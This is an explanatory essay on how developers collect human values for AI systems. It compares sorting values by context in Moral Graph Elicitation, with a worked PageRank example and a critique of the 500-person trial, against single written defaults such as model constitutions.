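# Resolving moral disagreement by sorting values into contexts when collecting values for AI systems

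## Collecting values for AI, and what it means for values to depend on context

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people, by interview, survey or vote, what an AI system should care about when it responds. Developers of language models can use the answers to decide how a model should behave. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing that contains almost every moral outlook, so it starts with no settled conduct. In a later stage, called post-training, developers train it to favour some ways of answering over others, which requires a specification of the behaviour they want. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call this an alignment target. They define it as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour so that training can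 raise the score. More loosely, it is the data or document that specifies how the model should behave.

Alignment targets take different forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the target is a set of comparisons in which paid workers judge which of two answers is better. One model learns to predict these judgments as a score, and another is trained to produce answers that score highly. In constitutional AI, the target is a short written list of principles, which a language model applies to make the comparisons itself.

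Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons why it is not enough for a model to do whatever its user wants. Some users want to cause harm. Others want something ordinary, such as votes for their party, but a model competing with rival models to get it may run campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. A simpler problem is that a user's wishes often don't determine the answer. For example, a user might tell a chatbot, "I am a Christian girl and am considering getting an abortion", and then ask, "what should I do?" The model can tell that she wants advice, but not what to advise.

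This request was one of three contentious ones that Klingefjord and colleagues offered to 500 Americans in a 2023 trial that asked what a chatbot should consider in its reply. Some participants wanted it to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pressing any other agenda on her. Others wanted it to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Some opened with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". A single reply can do a little of several of these things, but it has to leave something out and choose where to start, for example by sending her to an older member of her church or by asking what she wants.

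Klingefjord and colleagues attribute much of the conflict between people's answers to their circumstances. One person lives in a city and another in a small town, one is single and another has a family of twelve, and each has learned which values work where they live. Averaging the answers would lose that knowledge. But people also disagree because they believe different things about the facts or rank the same goods differently, and a list of answers alone does not show which of these causes is responsible.

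Developers can respond to the clash in at least three ways. They can sort by context, treating each of the two clashing values as right in different contexts, so that neither has to be rejected. Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), the method Klingefjord and colleagues tried in 2023, is the best-developed example. They can set a single default standard of behaviour, which the model applies to every user unless someone tells it otherwise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes ordinary training as already leaning this way, because it fits models to average preferences and rewards one coherent pattern of response. Or they can rely on user customization, letting each user or community set the model's values, usually within fixed limits. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) presents recent work of this kind as removing the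 need for a unified target.

### What "relative to context" can mean

The word "context" is central to sorting, but it has more than one meaning. In MGE, a context is a short description of a morally important feature of a situation, for example "When advising someone in distress". Philosophers of language use the word for facts about who is speaking, where, and by what standards. So two people can both say that right and wrong are relative to context and have almost nothing in common in their views.

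The least controversial of these views is situation-dependence, which holds that the right act varies with the circumstances but one moral standard applies to everyone. Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, gives the everyday example that Jack ought to pay George ten dollars and Mary ought not to, because only Jack borrowed money from him. In another example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, because law and custom differ. Harman was a relativist, but he did not count either case as relativism, because in each case a single principle (pay your debts, or drive on the side that law and custom designate) applies to both people.

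Harman turns this into a test. Suppose two people, A and B, are both subject to some moral demands, and a demand D applies to A but not to B. The test is whether a further demand, D′, applies to both of them and explains, given the differences in their situations, why D applies only to A. If D′ exists, the difference between A and B is one of situation. If it doesn't, they are subject to fundamentally different moral demands, which Harman calls normative moral relativism. In the case of the abortion request, someone who thinks a frightened fifteen-year-old and a married woman of thirty should hear different advice is not a relativist if they also think one principle, such as concern for how each woman's life will go, explains both answers.

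Relativity of standards, by contrast, is the view that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to some person's or group's moral standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) contrasts it with objectivism, the view that moral judgments are ordinarily true or false in an absolute sense. Anyone who accepts relativity of standards has to say whose standards count.

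According to agent relativism, the relevant standards are those of the person whose act is in question. Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* gives the example of Andrew, who carries a concealed handgun. Whether he does wrong depends on his own attitudes, or on those of the American moral community, and not on the attitudes of a European who disapproves. The girl in the abortion request describes herself as a Christian, and an agent relativist could use that to identify the standard that applies to her. But her religion may not be enough to settle the matter, because people belong to many groups at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose religion and nation hold opposite values concerning abortion. In such a case, agent relativism needs another way to choose between the groups, or it has to accept that the act is both right and wrong for the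 same person.

Appraiser relativism holds that the standards that decide a moral question are those of the person judging. The distinction between appraiser and agent relativism goes back to a 1976 article by the philosopher David Lyons, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* illustrates it with an example. Alice judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong, and Barbara judges that it was not. If Alice and Barbara come from groups with different norms, an appraiser relativist can call both judgments valid. An agent relativist would consider only the norms of Claudia's group. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether the appraiser is the user, the company, or the people whose answers went into the alignment target.

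The remaining sense concerns language. Contextualists hold that what a moral word refers to depends on who says it, much as "here" refers to different places depending on where someone says it. Suikkanen imagines Peter, a utilitarian whose moral standard approves only of what produces the most happiness, and Julia, whose standard approves of whatever a fully virtuous person would do. When both say "eating meat is wrong", Peter is saying that eating meat fails to maximise happiness, while Julia is saying that a fully virtuous person would not do it. The same rule gives "wrong" its meaning for both, but the rule refers to the speaker's own standard, so the sentence makes a different claim in each case. Harman draws a similar comparison with "tall". A man can be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and there is no further question whether he is simply tall. Speakers sometimes name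 the standard, as in Harman's example "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek", whose speaker then proposes to strike back.

Contextualism and appraiser relativism can overlap, since a contextualist may say that the judge's standards fix the meaning of "wrong". But the version of appraiser relativism that philosophers call truth relativism differs from contextualism. In truth relativism, Alice and Barbara mean the same thing by "wrong", and only the truth of what they say varies with the standards of whoever assesses it.

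### The same two verdicts on polygamy

Polygamy is the usual example for distinguishing these views. People in one society say that polygamy is wrong, and people in another say that it is not. If each group is speaking only of marriages in its own society, both can be right on any of the views above, though for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, who thinks polygamy is right in a society where it has good consequences and wrong in one where it has bad consequences. Both judgments are absolutely true once the speaker specifies the circumstances. A relativist could accept both judgments even if the two societies' circumstances were alike, on the ground that their fundamental values differ.

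Harman says we can tell whether two verdicts really conflict only if they concern the same particular case. For example, a man might be married to two women in a society that accepts polygamy. A visitor from a society that condemns polygamy says the marriage is wrong, while a neighbour says it is not.

| View | What settles whether the marriage is wrong | Do the visitor and the neighbour contradict each other? |
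|---|---|---|
| Situation-dependence | One standard for everyone, together with the facts of this marriage | Yes. At most one of them is right. |
| Agent relativism | The standards of the spouses' society | Yes. The neighbour is right and the visitor is mistaken. |
| Appraiser relativism (as truth relativism) | The standards of whoever assesses the claim | Yes. Each is right by their own standards, but nobody can count both as right by a single standard. |
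| Contextualism | The standards that fix what each speaker means by "wrong" | No. They ascribe different properties to the marriage, and both can speak truly. |

Critics of contextualism object that the visitor and the neighbour plainly disagree, and many contextualists reply that the disagreement is a conflict of attitudes.

The first row matters most for collecting values because its answer depends on which case is being considered. Two verdicts that are compatible when they concern different marriages contradict each other when they concern the same one. The abortion request is awkward because it describes a single girl so briefly that two readers may picture different people. One may imagine a teenager with loving parents, and the other an adult whose family would disown her. Their answers could then seem to conflict over one case when each reader has a different case in mind. The readers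 could also agree on every detail of the case and still disagree about the answer.

Ordinary people also differ on this question. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this by describing a moral disagreement to people and asking whether at most one side could be correct. In studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, people were more likely to say yes about robbery than about abortion, and more likely to say yes when the two sides shared a culture than when they came from very different ones. Participants in a value survey presumably vary in the same way. Two of them could agree that the right advice to the girl "depends on the context" when one means her circumstances and the other means her religion's standards.

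### Radical disagreement and two claims called pluralism

Some disagreements would disappear if people knew more. If two people differ over the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder, good enough evidence would end their dispute. Other disagreements come from self-interest, prejudice or hasty thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope to reach, with everyone fully informed and reasoning well. A disagreement about the abortion request is radical if both sides have all the facts, have thought carefully and still disagree, but not if it rests on a false belief about what abortion does to women's health.

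Identifying real cases is hard, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as reasoning badly. For example, many treat emotion as distorting moral judgment, while others think it sometimes helps people see what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any confident estimate of how much existing disagreement is radical may be premature until philosophers settle such questions.

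"Pluralism" causes more confusion, because writers on AI use it for several things. Often it means only that people's moral views differ, which hardly anyone denies. Value pluralism is the stronger claim that there are several basic goods that cannot be reduced to one. Its opposite is monism, for example the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that friendship or knowledge matters only for the pleasure it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls the stronger claim foundational pluralism and distinguishes it from the view that people face many different goods when they choose, which nearly everybody accepts. W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher of the early twentieth century, was a foundational pluralist who listed several basic duties and thought they could not all be derived from a single principle.

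Value pluralism can apply to a single person's choice. The girl may care about deciding for herself, about her faith and about her family, and find no common unit for weighing them. Pluralists point out that someone in her position can choose correctly and still reasonably regret what she gave up, which would be strange if she had only chosen more of the same good over less.

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Pluralist metaethics holds that more than one moral standard can be correct, with no neutral way to rank them. David Wong, its best-known defender, argues that human nature and the need for cooperation rule out many moralities but still allow more than one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Wong's view, the moralities that remain often share values, such as individual rights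 and social utility, but differ in which they put first. On such a view, a morality built around family and community and one built around individual freedom might give the girl opposite advice without either being mistaken.

A person can accept value pluralism without pluralist metaethics, or the reverse, because value pluralism concerns what is good and pluralist metaethics concerns how many answers to moral questions can be correct. Someone who accepts Ross's list of duties and insists that it binds everyone everywhere is a value pluralist who believes in one correct morality. If a society of utilitarians and a society of strict Kantians each had a single basic principle, a person who thought both codes correct would accept pluralist metaethics but find no plurality of values within either code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that value pluralism does not entail relativism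 and does not depend on any particular metaethical view.

Pluralism can still be hard to separate from relativism in practice. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely associated with value pluralism, held that objective values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure, but he rejected the label "relativism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his position might still concede something to relativism if nothing could rationally settle such a conflict. Writers on AI alignment do not always separate the two views. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) introduces pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, then makes the further claim that pluralism recognises values as culturally relative. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for AI systems that can represent several conceptions of the good, but notes that pluralism need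 not imply absolute moral relativism.

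## The case for sorting values by context

Klingefjord and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed Moral Graph Elicitation with Lowe, then a researcher at OpenAI, which funded the first trial. The method starts from a problem that any survey of values faces. After 500 people have each said what a chatbot should consider when the girl in the abortion request writes to it, someone has to turn their answers into guidance for one model. Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting methods that take the most popular value, compute an average, or use "bridging", which looks for statements that people from opposed camps both support.

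### Two reasons not to average or vote

One reason is that values depend heavily on people's circumstances, as with the city dweller and the family of twelve, and on their roles. Parents learn values specific to parenting. Doctors learn a bedside manner and the importance of informed consent, and they don't learn these by applying a general rule to a hospital. A vote across all situations loses this knowledge and tends to favor vague statements. Klingefjord and colleagues point to a public process that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran to collect principles for a model. The statements that won broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", which rule out so little that people can agree on them.

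The other reason to sort values by context, rather than vote on them, is that people's values improve over time. As people meet new situations, they notice things they used to overlook and get clearer about what matters to them. A vote records people's current values, when most are somewhere in the middle of that process. Klingefjord and colleagues write that averaging would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". A parent of four may have learned something about stubborn ten-year-olds that a new parent hasn't, but their votes count equally.

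These reasons call for different remedies. If values are contextual, the alignment target needs to record where each value applies. If values improve, it needs to record which values people move towards as they learn. A designer could do either alone, by listing values by situation without ranking them or by using a single ranking from naive to wise for all situations. MGE combines the two by storing judgments that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. However, only the first reason supports sorting by context. The second supports choosing the wiser values, and a value that loses in every context where people compare it is not assigned to any context.

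The second reason also assumes that a change in someone's values is often an improvement, and that other people can recognise it as one. Many changes are not improvements, as when people become more callous after a divorce or drop a principle because it has become hard to keep. The later steps of the procedure are meant to distinguish gains in wisdom from other changes.

Klingefjord and colleagues also consider markets and bargaining, but set them aside because both rely on deals among a fairly small number of parties. Their approach is closer to Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared object and eventually approves of it. For this to work with values, the object has to show how different people's contributions fit together.

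### From an interview to a values card

Each participant in the trial picked one of the three requests and told a second chatbot, the interviewer, how ChatGPT should approach it. The interviewer ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Most people don't naturally describe their values in a form that a model could use. They offer goals, rules or slogans, so the interviewer has to look for the values behind them. It can ask what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If the participant states a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask about someone the participant admires and what that person would notice.

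The questions focus on attention because Klingefjord and colleagues define values in terms of what people attend to when choosing. They start from the idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. In their example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Both criteria affect the choice, but only the second reflects something the person cares about for its own sake. They call any criterion that a person attends to when choosing an "attentional policy", and describe it as "constitutive" if the person regards attending to it as part of living well. A value is then a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

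A values card is the written record of one such set, with a title and a one-line summary on top. The card "Igniting Curiosity", from the parenting question, tells ChatGPT to attend to moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. (A chatbot can't see anyone's eyes, which is a small sign of a limitation the paper admits: the best values for a person in a situation may not be the best ones for a language model.)

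This format distinguishes values that share a name. "Honesty" becomes at least three cards, because one person trying to be honest attends to doubts about the evidence, another to how the listener might misread the words, and a third to whether the words feel true when spoken. In an ordinary survey, all three would tick the same box. The format can also distinguish people who use different words from people who care about different things, which is important for measuring how much they disagree.

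The software then merges duplicates. Before the participant sees a new card, it searches the existing pool for cards with similar lists of attentional policies, ignoring the titles, and a language model judges whether two cards express the same value. Cards match only if people following either list would pay attention to exactly the same things, and each card's writer would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool. Poor merging could make participants appear to agree when they don't, but when Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants afterwards, 95% said the merged card represented them well.

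### Stories, votes and arrows

MGE needs comparisons as well as cards, because the cards alone don't show which value a model should follow when two conflict. People judge which of two values is wiser, in a special sense that draws heavily on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. A person considers value *v*ₐ wiser than value *v*ᵦ in context *c* if, once they have learned to choose by *v*ₐ, they no longer need to choose by *v*ᵦ in *c*. That might be because *v*ₐ clarified what was really important about *v*ᵦ, or because it balanced *v*ᵦ adequately against other things that matter.

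To count as wiser, a new value must serve the old value's purpose; it is not enough for people to like it more. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with three values from the parenting question: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity could be a gain in wisdom when motivation is the problem, since both aim at a child's sense of achievement and curiosity serves that aim better. They did not see moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment as such a gain. A parent who makes that move has decided that something else matters, which the paper calls a shift in focus, and neither value replaces the other.

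People would find it hard to apply this definition directly, so the trial used stories. The software grouped cards that might be more and less wise versions of each other, and GPT-4 wrote a short first-person account of someone moving from one to the other. GPT-4 first stated what both values were really about, then what the person had come to understand about the old value, then how each item on the old list changed. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to stick to routines and follow role models but often felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, the narrator concluded that curiosity could bring achievement more enjoyably than force.

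The software picked three such stories close to each participant's own concerns, and the participant said whether the person in each story had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Under the rule described in the paper, if a simple majority of voters say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one and stores it with the context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the October 2023 report on the trial, gives a stricter rule. It lists a fourth possible answer, that the two values are unrelated or parallel concerns, and says the organisers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely scattered.

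In formal terms, a moral graph is a collection of five things, G = (S, C, U, V, E):

- **S**, the scenarios, which are situations where it is unclear how a language model should behave. In the trial these were users' questions, such as the abortion request.
- **C**, the contexts, such as "When advising someone in distress".
- **U**, the users, meaning the people who take part.
- **V**, the values, in the form of cards after merging.
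- **E**, the edges or arrows, each of which says that a user thinks one value wiser than another in a particular context.

The whole method is then a function, MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E), which takes scenarios and people and returns contexts, values and arrows. The contexts are outputs because a language model writes them from the scenarios, although participants see them when they vote. The design that preceded the trial, described in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, had no contexts of this kind. Each arrow belonged to a single prompt, and a model had to judge which other prompts were morally similar enough for the arrow to apply. A short description such as "When advising someone in distress" makes part of that judgment visible, since anyone can read it and ask whether a new conversation fits.

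"Wiser" is defined in terms of a person's own learning, but participants vote on a fictional person in a story that GPT-4 was instructed to make plausible. The institute calls the vote a proxy, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. That uncertainty has become more worrying since the trial, because Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that even short exchanges with a chatbot can shift what people value. One way to test the story's influence would be to write an equally persuasive story about someone who gives up curiosity for discipline, and see whether readers find that person wiser too. Klingefjord and colleagues hope eventually to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' own conversations.

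### Four ways of handling a conflict

Sorting by context is only one of the four ways the procedure handles conflicting answers, though it can easily get credit for the other three.

Klingefjord and colleagues first propose replacing a slogan with the value behind it. They think many apparent conflicts of value are illusory because one side has stated an ideological position, meaning a claim that aims to justify one political or social order over another. In the case of a girl considering an abortion, "Talk to the local religious leader" may express the thought that she should have wise mentors in her life. "Her body, her choice" may come from recognising that people have to live with their own decisions. Someone who rejects both slogans could easily accept both values. In its original design, the institute went further and said that an interview could take a participant from "white supremacy"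 to "protecting my community", because white supremacy is not a value by the institute's definition.

This is a powerful way of finding agreement, but the agreement is on a different question. Two people who both want the girl to have good mentors may still disagree about whether abortion is murder. The institute acknowledges this, reporting that Republicans and Democrats in the trial agreed on values for ChatGPT's reply despite their different views of abortion. A slogan may also have no suitable value behind it. The institute notes that some rules have none, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else the person cares about. At least one religious participant accepted the resulting card only for conversations with fellow Christians.

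The second way is to assign the values to different contexts, and only this one is sorting by context. Suppose one participant wants ChatGPT to comfort the girl, and another wants it to help her reason about her options. They may be thinking of different moments in the conversation. If the first value belongs to "When the user is in distress" and the second to "When the user has a decision to make", the model can follow both. Neither participant has to give up anything, provided that each had only one of those moments in mind. The context can also change during a conversation. If a user begins by asking for advice and then starts to panic, the model should switch values.

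Sometimes two values do conflict in the same context, as honesty and tact can. Participants may then find a balancing value that both sides consider wiser than their own. It might show a person when to put one ahead of the other, or how to respect both. The institute searched its data for cases in which a Republican had voted for one value, a Democrat had voted for another, and both judged a third value wiser than either, and it reports finding many. Balancing resembles sorting, because a balancing value may include instructions about when honesty comes first. But sorting keeps both original values, each in its own context, while a balancing value replaces them.

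If none of this works, MGE omits the comparison. The graph then does not rank the two values in that context, and the model may use its own discretion. Klingefjord and colleagues call a graph with such gaps pluralistic. They expect the unresolved cases to involve power, where one group can win only if another loses. Each group would then vote for its own value as the wiser one, and the arrows would form a loop. In the institute's first design, organisers were to delete the arrows and votes around such a loop and take the question to some other procedure. The later paper suggests voting or separate personalised models, so even the best-developed method of sorting needs rival methods for some disputes.

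Klingefjord and colleagues give a frequency for only one of the four, omission, which they put at about 4%. They do not divide the remaining cases among slogans, contexts and balancing values, though they say that replacing slogans resolved most of the disagreement. The small share of omissions shows that the whole procedure left few gaps, but not how often sorting by context was responsible.

### How the graph picks a winner

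Once the arrows are in place, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages, to get a recommendation from the graph. PageRank treats a link to a page as a vote for that page, and votes from pages with strong support count for more. In a moral graph, an arrow from B to A means that participants judged A wiser than B, and it passes some of B's score on to A. An advantage is that judgments can build on each other. If one participant says that A is wiser than B, and another says that D is wiser than A, D gains from both judgments even though nobody compared D with B.

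Three values from the trial's abortion question show how the arithmetic works and why contexts matter. B is giving the user a bulleted list of viewpoints, A is helping her find mentors or explore the options, and D is helping her think critically about the different views. Participants judged A better than B and D better than A, so the arrows run B→A→D.

Imagine a reader wandering around this graph. With probability 0.85, the usual setting for PageRank and known as the damping factor, the reader follows an arrow out of the current card. Otherwise the reader jumps to one of the three cards at random. D has no outgoing arrow, so a reader who would have followed one from D goes to a random card instead, which shares D's score equally among all three. A card's rank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. Writing r for rank, the three equations are:

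r(B) = 0.05 + 0.283 r(D)

r(A) = 0.05 + 0.283 r(D) + 0.85 r(B)

r(D) = 0.05 + 0.283 r(D) + 0.85 r(A)

The 0.05 is each card's third of the 0.15 chance of a random jump, and 0.283 is a third of 0.85. Since the ranks must add to 1, the solution is 0.184 for B, 0.341 for A and 0.474 for D. Counting incoming arrows would leave A and D tied at one each. PageRank puts D ahead because its arrow comes from a card that has some support.

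Suppose that in a second context the user only wants a quick overview of what people think. Participants might then reverse every judgment. They might decide that the list serves her best, that mentors are more than she asked for, and that critical coaching is even further from what she wants. The arrows would run D→A→B, and B would win with the score that D had before. The last row of the table shows the result if the organisers ignore the contexts and put all four arrows into one graph.

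| Graph | B: list of viewpoints | A: mentors and exploring | D: critical thinking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has a decision to make (B→A→D) | 0.184 | 0.341 | 0.474 | D |
| User wants a quick overview (D→A→B) | 0.474 | 0.341 | 0.184 | B |
| Both contexts merged | 0.257 | 0.486 | 0.257 | A |

A wins the merged graph even though participants did not judge it wisest in either context. It sits in the middle and more arrows touch it, so B and D both pass their whole score to A, while A splits its own between them. This is a small example of the first objection to averaging. A model that followed the merged graph would send everyone to a mentor, including the user who wanted a list and the one who needed help thinking. But A's win is not evidence that participants favour a compromise, because in head-to-head comparisons A beats B once and loses to it once, and the same is true of A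 and D.

The example works only because the judgments reverse between the contexts. If participants had drawn B→A→D in both, merging the contexts would change nothing, so separating them would be unnecessary. The algorithm can't determine which case real disagreements more closely resemble, because that depends on how people judge.

Passing votes along the arrows also assumes that people who find someone's value wiser than their own would trust that person's judgment of other values. In the institute's example, Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The institute suggests counting Alice's vote for Carla's value too, because Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about the matter. But Alice endorsed Betty's value, not her judgment of other people's values, and she might find Carla's value worse than her own. The institute presents this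 as a trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom, and its design includes an adjustable limit on how far votes pass up the chain of arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold for at least one step in their data and needs more study.

They also offer some evidence that following the graph's arrows can identify expertise. In 60 of the conversations about the abortion question, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As the researchers added more participants' judgments to the graph, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This happened without anyone deciding in advance who counted as an expert. But the evidence covers only one value in one scenario, from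 roughly thirteen conversations, and people who have faced a decision are not necessarily wise about it.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The organisers recruited the 500 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Besides the abortion request, participants could choose a parent's question about a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons the January 6 rioters used at the US Capitol. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

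Several results suggest that people could do what the method asked of them. Participants disagreed about the direction of very few arrows, and they judged values from other scenarios to be wise for their own about as often as values from the same scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that 71% found their own thinking clearer afterwards, and that Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did.

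Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening answer was, and found no correlation with whether people said their values expressed what they cared about. If the interviewer were talking people out of their convictions and handing them something bland, those with the most ideological opening answers should have felt less well represented by their cards. This is reassuring, but only if people would notice and mind the chatbot changing their position. Someone gently led elsewhere by a friendly interviewer might report feeling very well understood. The institute had identified this risk before the trial as "leading the witness".

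Researchers showed participants their own card in the final graph, between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. 89% said yes, including people whose values had not won. An appendix to the same paper goes further, presenting the figure as the share of people with less wise values who endorse the winning value ahead of their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports it as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. But the question was about position, so it supports the weaker claim that participants thought their values were treated fairly. A participant can think this and still believe that her value is right and the winner wrong, much as a losing candidate can accept an election result.

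For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two deliberations, each with 300 Americans, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One repeated Anthropic's earlier exercise in choosing general rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion request. MGE scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. The abortion comparison is helpful because it holds the topic constant, but the participants' experiences differed in almost every other way. MGE participants had a personal conversation with an attentive chatbot and received a written card about what mattered to them, while Pol.is participants voted on strangers' comments. The interview alone could explain the difference in satisfaction, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether contexts and arrows are a better way to combine answers.

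The survey also had no question about whether the organisers had consulted the right group of people, which is part of what makes a public process legitimate. All the participants were American, so the trial could not show whether people from countries with very different cultures would agree as readily. Klingefjord and colleagues mention Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where the result might differ.

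### A graph without a trained model

The trial's largest omission is that no participant used a model trained on the graph. Participants judged a process and a diagram. The institute pointed this out itself in 2023, and predicted that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked. Someone who accepts that another value ranks above their own on a chart may still object when a chatbot uses that value to advise their daughter.

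Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on these values. In the first, the model writes several replies to a question, and software identifies the context and looks up the highest-ranking value there. People or another language model then score each reply by how well it follows that value, and training pushes the model towards high scores. The process repeats at each turn of the conversation, because the context may have changed. In the second, the model writes a reply for every value that applies, and training teaches it to prefer replies based on wiser values. With either method, misidentifying the context would lead the model to apply the wrong value, even if participants had compared the values carefully.

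The paper's nearest thing to a demonstration involved no training. One author played a parent whose child did not want to take the Ritalin a doctor had prescribed, and GPT-4, following a prompt, chose suitable cards from the graph and based its replies on them. Claude 2.1, which chose principles from its constitution for the same conversation, mostly advised the parent to talk to the doctor and the teachers. The contrast helps show what the graph is for, but one conversation with someone who designed the method is weak evidence of how it would perform with ordinary users.

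The authors wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether people preferred it. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord planned to produce an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by paid workers and an academic paper in four to six months. The grant's final report says only that other sources had funded the work, and gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* describes the project as a large-scale "synthetic" moral graph, meaning one generated by language models rather than collected from people.

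In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 trained on artificial conversations about harmful, painful or exploratory questions. For each question, a language model followed a series of prompts to work out which attentional policies fitted the person's situation and write a reply based on them. WiseLLama-8B can mark which parts of an answer come from which consideration, so a reader can inspect its reasoning in roughly the way the authors had hoped. But the 500 Americans had no part in choosing the values, which came from a language model's reasoning. The model's public page reports no evaluation, and according to that page, no paper accompanies the model.

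As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a model trained on the graph that participants built. Edelman and colleagues state that MGE does not include using the winning values to write or select replies. They list as open questions whether values collected this way can reliably guide a model's behaviour and whether the method can handle larger and more diverse populations. The Meaning Alignment Institute's interests have also broadened. In 2026 its *Model Integrity and Character* praised Anthropic's new 84-page constitution for Claude, which the company wrote to cover every context at once, as a better approach than a long list of binary rules.

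## The case for one default for everyone

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is an example of a single default. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. One reason to have such a document is that a model has to answer people who haven't chosen any settings. The girl in the abortion request, for example, has probably never opened a settings page. The way a model treats these people is its default, even if nobody wrote it down. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey about the Model Spec, concedes that no single set of behaviour is ever likely to suit everyone. The company still wants public input on the defaults because they are "powerful".

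People can also inspect a written default. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than many opaque choices by crowdworkers. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's approach, and released the text into the public domain in February 2025. Someone who thinks a model mishandled the girl's question can point to a sentence in the document and argue for changing it. Her parents or doctor can also find out roughly what answer the model would give her.

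A single default also treats people equally. A model that gave the girl one moral answer because she called herself a Christian, and gave someone in the same position another, would be inferring her convictions from a label. Anthropic's 2023 constitution discouraged this with a principle favouring the response that makes "the fewest assumptions about the user" without support in the conversation. Fairness can also come from the procedure that produces the standard. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that alignment requires principles that people widely regard as fair, not the discovery of the true moral theory. People who dislike the result may still accept it if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. If that is right, people can live under one standard without agreeing on ethics or declaring both sides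 correct.

Some questions also need a common answer because other people bear the consequences. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a security company that wants phishing emails to train its filters. A scammer could use the same emails on real victims. Sorting by context could allow the emails for the company and forbid them for the scammer. But someone still has to decide who counts as a security company, and the potential victims have an interest in that rule being the same for everyone.

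### From public votes to a constitution

Most single defaults come from a company's own staff. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to have the public write one instead, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter attracted more junk submissions.

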